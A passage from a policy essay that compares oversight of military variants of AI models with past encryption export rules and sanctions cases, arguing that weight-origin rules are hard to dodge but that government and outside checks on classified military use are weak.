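Encryption is a closer comparison because software is also easy to copy. But the Commerce Department approved RSA's Australian product because different people had built it from different code. A government variant of an AI model could never meet that condition, because it starts from the parent's weights and gets most of its abilities from them. Tarn Federal would have to hire its own researchers abroad and train a frontier model from scratch, when it only wanted a light retraining. A rule based on the origin of the weights would therefore be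 much harder to avoid through a subsidiary than the encryption rules were.

The AI case also differs because training is shared. Training material written for a military variant could change the public model too, whereas nothing Halliburton's subsidiary did on an Iranian gas field changed how the parent's drills worked in Texas.

The government's position is also different in military AI. In the Iranian case, the United States wrote the rule and wanted less business done with Iran, the customer's country, so Congress had strong reason to close the gap once it had the votes. Germany had less reason to close its own gap, because some officials were content for Saudi Arabia to get the bombs. In American military AI, the government both buys the model and interprets the law that limits its use, so the executive branch is unlikely to make a developer apply its stricter public usage policy to the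 Pentagon.

Congress or shareholders could still do so, as Congress did with the sanctions. But the New York pension funds had advantages that outsiders lack with AI. They owned shares in Halliburton, the subsidiary's business in Iran was publicly known, and the law already barred the parent from doing that business itself. No law forbids most of the military uses that AI developers have promised to prevent, and outsiders may never learn of such uses on a classified network.
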